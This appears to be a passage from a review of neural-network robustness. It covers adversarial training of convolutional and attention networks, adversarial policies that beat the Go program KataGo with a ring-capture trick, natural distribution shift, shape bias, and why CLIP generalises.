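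The gap between old and new convolutional designs is much larger than the gap between convolution and attention. ConvNeXt-S beats ResNet-152 by 7.6 points with fewer weights, and trails Swin-S by 1.3 points. With 1,000 test images, each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so even the 2.2-point lead of Swin-L over ConvNeXt-L is weak evidence for attention. The plain ViT, which has the weakest prior, does worse than ConvNeXt and Swin networks that have little more than half as many weights.

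Liu and colleagues believe the newer designs are robust because they process the image in patches, use larger filters, and have fewer activation and normalisation layers. They did not test these features separately, and Singh and colleagues' results contradict the claim about patches. Some of the advantage over ResNets may also come from training, since several of the newer training techniques don't suit ResNets.

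Those techniques have a large effect. Swin-S scored 48.7% with plain adversarial training and 55.6% with the best combination, as large a gain as quadrupling the network's size. Mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels, contributed 5.2 of the 6.9 points. Pretraining helped very little here. Starting Swin-B from a network trained on ImageNet-21K, a collection of 14 million images, sped up training but raised final robust accuracy only from 57.3% to 57.4%. Starting ViT-B from CLIP, a model that matches images with text, lowered robust accuracy from 49.7% to 42.8%. Singh and colleagues also found that pretraining on ImageNet-21K gave no advantage over pretraining on ImageNet. The gains of five to ten points they report are measured against random starting weights, with only 50 epochs of training.

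Pretraining matters more when the final task has few images. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) used adversarial training to adapt 40 pretrained networks, built on 19 architectures, to six small datasets, such as photographs of flowers and aircraft. All of this training used ℓ∞ attacks at 4/255. The tests covered clean images, attacks in three norms, and common corruptions.

The most robust configuration on every dataset was a convolutional network. The best overall, a ConvNeXt with 80 to 90 million weights pretrained on the large ImageNet-22K collection, scored 66% averaged over all datasets and tests. The best network with 25 to 30 million weights scored 55%, and the best with 5 to 10 million scored 53%. Training mattered even more than size. The best average was 41% with five epochs instead of 50, and 43% when only the final layer was retrained.

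Networks that mix convolution and attention took second and third place and performed most consistently across different kinds of perturbation. But the large category contained only one purely convolutional design and one mixed one, so the result may reflect ConvNeXt's particular design more than convolution in general. The search for good training settings also gave each network equal computation rather than an equal number of trials, which favours networks that train quickly.

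The RobustBench leaderboard is split the same way, with a convolutional network first on CIFAR-10 and a Swin transformer first on ImageNet. In all these comparisons, switching from convolution to attention raises or lowers ℓ∞ robustness by a few points, while changes in size and training often shift it by five points or more.

### A ring of stones

Go allows a more specific test than image classification, where scores don't show what a network has misunderstood. Researchers found a particular mistake in the strongest Go programs and had reason to suspect that convolution caused it.

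In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to it are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, uses a convolutional network to suggest moves and estimate who is winning, and then searches ahead. The number of visits measures how much it searches before each move. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) puts the threshold for superhuman play at about 64 visits.

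Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights or gradients. It learned by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo and used that copy to predict replies during its search. Training the attacker took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won more than 97% of games against a superhuman version. It still won 72% of games when KataGo used ten million search visits per move.

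The attacker loses to human amateurs but beats KataGo by luring it into one mistake, which the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes. The attacker builds a small group, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring of its own stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring. KataGo has many chances to save its stones, but its confidence stays high until the attacker captures the entire ring, which usually decides the game. Human experts have learned to use this attack without a computer's help, and it also works against other leading Go programs.

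No perturbation budget applies here, since the attacker makes only legal moves and plays towards positions that KataGo misjudges. The attack combines shifted data and adversarial attack, which image tests keep separate. Large rings are rare in ordinary games, so the positions are unlike the training data, and an opponent has chosen them for that reason.

KataGo's developer suggested a cause in the discussion of *Go has been un-solved*, a LessWrong post. A convolutional network may judge a group's safety by passing information about liberties from each stone to its neighbours, layer by layer. This works for small rings, which a few layers can cover and which appear constantly in training. Large rings that are in danger probably occur naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand, so training does little to correct a rule that fails on them.

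Such a rule could go wrong when stones form a ring. In a simple version, each stone adds its own liberties to the total it receives from one neighbour and passes the sum to the next. The count is correct for a line of stones because it stops at the end, but a ring has no end, so after two trips a ring with 5 liberties appears to have 10. The network would then evaluate its stones as safe when they are close to capture.

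The hypothesis is that convolution makes a local rule so easy to learn that the trained network relies on it. Distance across the board can't be the problem by itself, because KataGo's network at the time had 40 blocks of layers, more than enough for information to cross the board. It also used global pooling, which gives every position a summary of the whole board.

### A Go player without convolution

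Tseng and colleagues tested this by building a Go player around a vision transformer. They trained it through self-play, using a recipe similar to KataGo's and no games from convolutional players. Training the 16-layer network took 563 days of processor time on a V100 graphics processor. The player was weaker than a convolutional one given the same computation per move, but with 32,768 visits it reached the level of top human players. It won two of three games against professionals.

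The original attacker, which had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of games against the transformer playing with 512 visits per move. An attacker that loses to amateurs should never beat such a strong player, so the transformer evidently shares the weakness to some degree. Tseng and colleagues then continued the attacker's training against the transformer. The new version won 78% of games, even with the transformer searching 65,536 visits per move, 128 times as many as in the first test. The extra visits can't explain the rise, because more search normally makes a Go program harder to beat.

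This result matches experience with image classifiers, where attacks transferred from another model are often too weak to test a defence. The transformer would have looked like a nearly complete solution if it had been tested only against the existing attacker.

The original form of the attack might still exploit convolution. A reader who had suspected convolution raised this possibility in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about the experiments. He conceded that the transformer had proved him wrong, but noted that the attack on it looked different, tending to leave small groups inside the ring and fill most of the board. However, attacks on convolutional players also vary in the size of the ring and the shape of the group inside it. An attacker has little reason to look further once it finds a version that works, so the form it settles on is weak evidence about the victim's architecture.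 The original attacker's few wins also suggest that the two kinds of player have the same weakness.

### What the transformer result rules out

The experiment shows that the mistake can occur without convolution, though convolution may still contribute to it in KataGo. Tseng and colleagues leave open whether a much deeper transformer or some other architecture would avoid it. The transformer misjudged rings even on 11-by-11 boards, where attention can link any two points in one layer, so being able to compare distant points evidently didn't lead it to learn the right comparison. A transformer can also learn a local rule, and if that rule gives the right answer in nearly every training game, training gives the network no incentive to replace it.

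Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause, since a program that plays only against copies of itself may never explore the positions that would expose its mistakes. But later evidence suggests that self-play isn't necessary either. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, trained a small convolutional network on a million games between strong human players, with no self-play. Starting from positions that already contained a ring, it lost 70.44% of games to the original attacker. Strong human players rarely produce large rings under threat, so both kinds of training data contain few such positions. The network was much weaker than KataGo, though, and may have lost some of these games for other reasons.

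If rare positions are the cause, adding them to the training should help. Tseng and colleagues examined two attempts to do this with convolutional players. In the first, KataGo's developer started a small share of its practice games, initially 0.08%, from ring positions. In the second, Tseng and colleagues alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The table compares how each program did against a new or further-trained attacker.

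| Player | Protection | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Practice on ring positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Practice against successive attackers | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer player | None | 65,536 | 78% |

Both kinds of practice taught KataGo to beat the attackers it had seen and made new attacks harder to find. But new attackers still won, mostly with another kind of ring. One ring attacker used less than 5% of the computation spent on the nine-round player and beat it in 81% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. To a human, the variations on the ring are minor, and the defence is about equally easy in all of them. The convolutional networks seem to learn each variation largely separately, without learning the general idea of a ring. Another attacker didn't need a ring. It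 lured the December 2023 KataGo, which had practised on ring positions, into giving away two stones at a critical moment, and won 91% of games at 512 visits. When KataGo searched more, this trick worked less well than the ring attacks.

The table can't be used to rank convolution against attention, because the attackers had different amounts of training and the transformer was a weaker player than KataGo. The transformer also wasn't trained on rings in any of these experiments. Training it on them would show whether it generalises better from the same examples.

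### Mixing convolution and attention

Ju and colleagues compare the architectures more closely. Their network, ResTNet, alternates convolutional and attention blocks. They trained it and the purely convolutional network, each with ten blocks, on the same human games. They took starting positions from 24 games containing rings, which the researchers who discovered the attack had published. Each network played 30 games from each position against the original attacker.

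The mixed network lost 23.91% of these games, compared with 70.44% for the convolutional one. It also made smaller errors in predicting who would finally own each point of the board. Ju and colleagues also tested the networks on ladders, long zigzag chases across the board that players must work out to the end. They froze each network and trained a small added output to predict from its internal features whether the chased stones would escape. The predictions were right 80.01% of the time for the mixed network and 59.15% for the convolutional one. So attention does help with patterns that span the board, at least when the training data are the same.

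In Go, networks with more attention did not always play better. Ju and colleagues trained six-block networks through self-play on 9-by-9 boards and matched them against four versions of KataGo. The purely convolutional network won 54.60% of its games and the purely attention-based one 39.85%. The best network, which repeated a sequence of two convolutional blocks and one attention block, won 60.80%. A network with the same number of each kind of block, but with attention first, won only 43.90%. Small image classifiers similarly benefited from a convolutional stem, which processes local detail before the network makes global comparisons. The pure attention network had less than half as many weights as the convolutional one, and it also ran more slowly, a disadvantage in timed games.

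ResTNet's 23.91% loss rate is a transfer result, like the transformer's 2.5%, because the attacker had trained against KataGo. Ju and colleagues did not train an attacker against ResTNet itself. Until someone does, its lower loss rate doesn't show that the weakness is gone. KataGo has also recently added support for transformer networks, reportedly because they play much better for the same amount of computation. Better play alone is unlikely to remove the weakness, since KataGo was already far stronger than any human when the attacker beat it at ten million visits.

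## Natural distribution shift: architecture against training data

In Go, replacing convolution with attention did not stop a program from misjudging large rings, and the most likely remaining cause was that such rings are rare in training games. Whether architecture or training data matters more is simpler to study in image classifiers tested on new photographs that no attacker has altered. If accuracy on these photographs depends mostly on the training data, structural priors help little against this kind of shift.

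### Shape and texture

An early hypothesis blamed the features that convolutional networks learn. People recognise a cat mainly by its outline, but a network might recognise it by its fur, and noise or bad weather easily destroys such fine texture. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested this with images in which shape and texture disagree. A program repainted a photograph of one object with the surface of another, for example a cat with the skin of an elephant. Every image in this cue-conflict test has two reasonable labels, and the score counts only the answers that match one of them:

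shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

If a network gives the shape label for 20 images, the texture label for 60 and some other label for 20, its shape bias is 25%.

On 1,280 such images, people had a shape bias of 95.9%. Among networks trained on ImageNet, AlexNet had 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%. These four networks learned from the same photographs, so the differences between them suggest that architecture has some influence on shape bias.

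Changing the training images had a much larger effect. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which keeps the outlines but makes the texture useless for telling classes apart. A ResNet-50 trained on this dataset, Stylized-ImageNet, had a shape bias of 81%. They concluded that the bias towards texture comes from ImageNet, where texture is usually enough to identify the class. As evidence, they used a version of ResNet-50 that can combine information only within patches of 9 by 9 pixels. Its top five predictions included the correct class for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet images but only 10.0% of the repainted ones.

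They also argued that using shape makes networks robust. Training on both sets of images lowered the error on ImageNet-C from 76.7 to 69.3, on a scale where AlexNet scores 100, and helped with 13 of the 15 corruptions. It also lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.5 points. But repainting also exposes the network to a huge variety of distortions, which could improve robustness even if the network's use of shape didn't change. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, point to a later training method that increased shape bias without improving accuracy on corrupted images.

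### Measuring robustness apart from accuracy

Corruptions are only a proxy for the changes a classifier encounters in use. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, including seven natural shifts with unmodified images. Two of these were ImageNet-V2, for which researchers repeated ImageNet's collection procedure about a decade later, and ObjectNet, which shows objects against unusual backgrounds and from unusual angles.

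A better classifier usually does better on new images as well, so higher accuracy on them doesn't by itself show greater robustness. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted a curve β to the standard models, which predicts accuracy on the new images from accuracy on the old ones. A model's effective robustness is the amount by which it beats that prediction:

ρ = accuracy on new images − β(accuracy on old images).

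Suppose standard networks with 75% accuracy on ImageNet typically score 63% on ImageNet-V2, and those with 80% score 69%. A new architecture that scores 80% and 69% beats the weaker networks by six points on ImageNet-V2, but its effective robustness is zero because standard networks with the same ImageNet accuracy would do as well. A model that scores 75% and 69% has an effective robustness of six points.

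A technique can also raise this number by damaging the network. If it lowers accuracy on the old images by ten points and on the new ones by five, the network may end up above the curve and still be worse on both. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in accuracy on the new images when a technique is added to a given network. Adversarially trained networks, for example, had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points but a relative robustness of −8.5 points on sets of neighbouring video frames, where a network has to classify every frame in a set correctly.

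Architecture hardly affected effective robustness. The 78 standard models ranged from AlexNet to EfficientNet, and their ImageNet accuracy predicted their ImageNet-V2 accuracy almost perfectly (r² = 1.00, or 0.95 for ObjectNet). On shifts between datasets, most of the accurate models above the curve fitted to these standard models had trained on far more data, and their gains were small. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes was 2.1 points above the curve, and networks trained on a billion Instagram images were 1.5 points above it. A ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images was 0.23 points below it, so the number of images alone doesn't explain the gains. When Taori and colleagues trained networks on subsets of ImageNet, from a half down to a thirty-second of its size, accuracy fell but effective robustness did not change.

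Robustness to artificial changes was also a poor predictor of robustness to natural shifts. Among the models with extra data or some robustness technique, effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 correlated at 0.24 with effective robustness to corruptions and at −0.05 with effective robustness to PGD attacks. The gains of cortex-like front ends on ImageNet-C are therefore weak evidence that these front ends would help with new photographs.

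### Thousands of models on one line

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) extended the comparison to more than 3,000 models and to satellite and wildlife images. The researchers converted each accuracy to a position on the normal curve, Φ⁻¹(accuracy), and used R² to measure how closely the models followed a straight line, with 1 being a perfect fit.

| Training images | New images | Models | R² |
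|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a repeat of the original collection | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes taken from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras | Cameras in new places, networks pretrained on ImageNet | 66 | 0.881 |
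| Wildlife cameras | Cameras in new places, networks trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

The CIFAR-10 models include nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests, which have neither convolution nor attention. They are much less accurate than deep networks but lie on the same line. Changing a network's size, training time or number of training images moved it only along the line.

The last two rows leave more room for other influences. A model's typical distance from the line is about 5% of the spread between models when R² is 0.997, 34% when it is 0.881, and 68% when it is 0.536. These distances include random variation between training runs, so they are only an upper limit on what architecture could explain.

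### Why models might share a line

Miller and colleagues offer a simple explanation. Suppose two classes form round clouds centred at μ and −μ, with the same spread σ in every direction, and a linear classifier has weights θ of length 1. It is correct with probability Φ(θ·μ/σ). In the new data, the centres move to αμ + βΔ and its negative, where Δ is a random direction and β is now the size of the move, and the spread becomes γσ. Then

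Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + β(θ·Δ)/(γσ).

In d dimensions, a random direction overlaps with any fixed θ by only about 1/√d, so the last term almost disappears when d is large. The remaining terms give the same straight line for every classifier. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a classifier with 90% accuracy on the old data gets about 81.5% on the new data, and one with 95% gets about 87.5%.

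The argument doesn't depend on how the classifier got its weights, provided that nothing in its training or design carried information about Δ. Pretraining images can carry such information if they resemble the new data, and so can a structural prior. Built-in rotation symmetry can help with rotated inputs because the designer knew what kind of change to expect, but designers usually don't know how data from a new hospital or camera will differ.

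Attacks seem to differ from natural shift because an attacker chooses Δ after inspecting θ. This can make the formula's last term large, so two classifiers with the same accuracy on ordinary data can differ greatly in accuracy under attack.

The pattern sometimes fails on real data. On tissue slides from Camelyon17, networks with 95% accuracy on slides from familiar hospitals scored from about 50% (chance) to 95% on slides from a new one. The variation remained when Miller and colleagues averaged ten training runs of each model. The 2.3-point gain of the quarter-turn equivariant ConvNeXt on Camelyon17 is therefore hard to interpret. On CIFAR-10 images with ordinary Gaussian noise, R² was only 0.44. As the theory predicts, it rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same balance of coarse and fine detail as the images.

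*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy training data combined with many irrelevant features can reverse the relationship between accuracy on old and new data, so that the models most accurate on old data are the least accurate on new data. Choosing an architecture by its ordinary test score would then favour one that does poorly on new data.

### The source of CLIP's robustness

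CLIP, a model that matches images with text, was the first large exception on several natural shifts. Standard networks lose about 12 points of accuracy on ImageNet-V2, while CLIP models lose about 6. CLIP's developers had already found that its architecture and size did not affect its effective robustness. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested five other explanations for its robustness: the number of training images, the kind of images, the training captions, the text prompts for classification, and the contrastive loss, which pulls matching pairs together.

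A test of whether training on captions makes models more robust used the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. One ResNet-50 learned to match the photographs with their text, and another learned to predict the usual class labels. Both had about the same accuracy on shifted data as other ImageNet models with similar ImageNet accuracy, so training on text made little difference to robustness when the images were the same.

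They then removed most of the language from CLIP-style training but kept the same kind of images. They trained a vision transformer first on 15 million Flickr images without the captions, then on class labels that a program had found by searching the captions for class names. This classifier scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets. A CLIP model trained on the same 15 million images scored 37.9% and 19.9%. Both had higher effective robustness than networks trained on ImageNet.

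Changing the prompts or using other contrastive losses on ImageNet also brought no real gain. Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from its more diverse training images. Their experiments are stronger evidence that the images matter than that diversity does, because the Flickr and ImageNet collections differ in many ways. The networks were also weak, with the best one trained on the full original captions reaching only 31.5% on ImageNet, so the experiments would have missed effects that appear only in accurate models. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still described the cause of CLIP's robustness as an open question.

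### Comparing methods under equal conditions

Researchers have also proposed many training methods for handling data from new sources. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a common test for methods that train a network on several sources before it is tested on an unseen one. One of its seven datasets, PACS, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and a network might train on three of these and be tested on the fourth.

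They compared eight specialised methods with ordinary training, which minimises the average error over all the sources. They tried each method with 20 random choices of settings for each test source and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in all. Ordinary training matched or beat the specialised methods across the datasets. It also beat the best published results they cite, for example by 85.7% to 84.5% on PACS.

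Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used a ResNet-50, while much of the earlier work had used a ResNet-18, so the larger network may account for some of the improvement over published results. The comparison within DomainBed is fairer because all methods used the same network on each dataset.

Researchers who try several settings and report the one that works best on the test source use information they would not have in practice, since images from a new source are by definition unavailable during training. For DomainBed, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz instead chose settings with held-out images from the training sources, or by leaving out one training source at a time, and reported selection on the test source separately. The adjustable parts of a structural prior, such as the strength of a VOneNet's noise, should also be set without the test source.

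### Can a bias predict generalisation?

If using shape makes networks robust, networks with more shape bias should generalise better. Gavrikov and Keuper tested this on 48 ImageNet models that shared the ResNet-50 architecture but were trained differently. Besides shape bias, they measured how well each network recognised images that contained only coarse or only fine detail, relative to its accuracy on complete images. They also measured the critical band, the range of detail at which added noise disrupts recognition most. This band is wider in networks than in people, where it spans about one octave, a twofold difference between the coarsest and finest detail.

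None of these biases predicted generalisation across all the tests, which covered images like the training data, corrupted images, sketches and other renditions, and PGD attacks. Shape bias correlated strongly and consistently with lower accuracy on images like the training data. Higher accuracy on fine detail, which looks like noise to people, unexpectedly correlated with better generalisation. Many correlations from earlier studies vanished when the models shared an architecture, which suggests that differences between architectures had produced them.

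Mixing networks trained by different methods can mislead in the same way. Adversarial training tends to increase both shape bias and accuracy under attack, so the two will correlate in a collection of adversarially trained and ordinary networks even if shape bias contributes nothing to robustness. Gavrikov and Keuper found that adversarially trained networks often followed different, sometimes opposite, trends from the rest. They also found that accuracy under PGD was unrelated to accuracy on most other tests.

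Their study can't show how much architecture matters, because it held architecture fixed. The large surveys compare many architectures, but researchers designed almost all of them to raise ordinary accuracy. A shared line therefore shows that redesigning for ordinary accuracy rarely brings extra robustness, but it doesn't rule out that a design made for a particular shift could. To establish a cause, researchers have to change one thing and hold the rest fixed.

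### Installing a bias through training

Two recent studies do this with shape bias, and both leave the architecture unchanged. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, imitated how human sight matures from birth to age 25. Each round of training corresponds to some number of months of development. The first images are blurred and nearly grey, with faint patterns filtered out. Sharpness, colour and faint patterns return on schedules fitted to measurements of infants, children and adults.

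In a ResNet-50 trained on 1.5 million images, the strongest version of this "diet" raised shape bias from 0.34 to 0.90. A milder, balanced version raised it to 0.70 and slightly improved ordinary accuracy, from 62.99% to 65.03%. Lu and colleagues had chosen these versions partly for their shape bias, but on a smaller dataset, and did not retune them. The balanced version also increased shape bias in eight other architectures, including transformers. Removing weak patterns had the largest effect, producing a shape bias of 0.73 on its own, compared with only 0.41 for blur alone.

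Lu and colleagues also ran a test without repainted textures, in which the arrangement of a natural scene forms a simple hidden shape. Their strongest network named the shape in 36.21% of the images, compared with 8.71% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 15.17% for GPT-4o, since superseded. A network trained on repainted images named it in only 14.32%, despite its high cue-conflict score. A high shape bias on the cue-conflict test therefore doesn't guarantee that a network can combine parts into a whole shape.

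On heavily corrupted images, the balanced version was at least twice as accurate as the ordinary network. At the strongest PGD setting tested, the balanced version scored 39% and the ordinary network 11%. This attack was evidently mild, since ordinary networks score about zero under strong attacks at the standard budgets. Lu and colleagues also report better results than adversarial training against "black-box attacks", but these were only random noise.

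In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) used event-camera data to increase a network's shape bias. An event camera records only changes in brightness, so it captures moving edges but not uniform surfaces. They trained a teacher network on event recordings of ImageNet pictures. They trained the student, a ResNet-34, both to classify the ordinary photographs and to match the teacher's probabilities for the same pictures. The student's shape bias rose from 0.212 to 0.375, and its clean accuracy fell from 73.9% to 69.7%.

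Kihara and colleagues tested five architectures with FGSM and PGD at budgets of 0.25/255, 0.5/255 and 1/255. The students beat ordinary networks in 19 of these 30 settings. The three older designs gained in 17 of 18 settings, while ConvNeXt-Base and a network with very large filters gained in only 2 of 12 and lost up to 20.7 points. The largest budget is a quarter of the ImageNet standard, and they did not test with AutoAttack. When they retrained the ResNet-34 and its student with a stronger modern recipe, the student's advantage under attack disappeared.

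More of the gain on changed images remained with the stronger recipe. The student scored 28.1% on ImageNet-Sketch, a collection of black-and-white drawings, compared with 23.7% for the ordinary network. Because its clean accuracy was lower, both its effective and relative robustness improved. About two points of this gain remained with the stronger recipe. Sketches contain little colour or texture, so a bias towards edges suits this shift. A teacher trained on computer-drawn outlines of ordinary photographs did almost as well, so the gain on sketches doesn't require an event camera.

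### Shifts where structure may help

Some results favour architecture. When researchers matched a small vision transformer and a ResNet-50 for size and clean accuracy, the transformer was more accurate on shifted data, and no change they made to the ResNet's training closed the gap. This advantage is essentially effective robustness, and it conflicts with the idea that all architectures fall on one line relating clean accuracy to accuracy on shifted data.

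A second case comes from the survey by Taori and colleagues, which tested models on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, toys and other renditions of ImageNet objects. Among models trained without extra data, an adversarially trained network with added layers that smooth its internal features had the highest effective robustness, at 22.7 points. Its relative robustness was also positive, at 5.7 points. However, adversarial training alone can help on ImageNet-R, so the smoothing layers may account for only part of the gain.

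In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) replaced ReLU in the image network of CLIP models with a smoother function, then trained the models further on CIFAR-10. A setting β, unrelated to the curve β above, controls the smoothness. The function is ReLU at β = 1 and becomes smoother as β decreases. The table shows the results for a ResNet-50 with a PGD budget of 0.03.

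| β | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | CIFAR-10.2 | CIFAR-10 under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (ReLU) | 96.01% | 90.20% | 86.00% | 41.21% |
| 0.9 | 96.23% | 90.90% | 86.00% | 40.68% |
| 0.8 | 96.36% | 91.35% | 87.65% | 28.07% |
| 0.7 | 96.69% | 92.30% | 87.15% | 26.59% |

Smoothing improves accuracy on both newly collected test sets, but the gains are not clearly larger than the gain on the original test set would predict. Lowering β from 1 to 0.7 reduces the error rate by about 17% on CIFAR-10, 21% on CIFAR-10.1 and 8% on CIFAR-10.2. Chang and colleagues also identified the best β from averages that include the new test sets, the kind of selection DomainBed was meant to expose. On wildlife camera images, the best β was 0.9, which raised a ResNet-101's score on new cameras from 27.47 to 30.93 but slightly lowered a ResNet-50's.

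They interpret the last column as a trade-off, in which simpler functions generalise better and more complex ones resist attack better, but the attack results don't support this. With ReLU, one-step FGSM reduced accuracy to 53.90%, while an iterated version of the same attack left it at 88.29%. That is a standard sign of poor gradients or badly chosen attack settings. Smoother activations may have given PGD better gradients to follow, in which case the ReLU networks were just as easy to fool. Running AutoAttack at each value of β would be a simple check.
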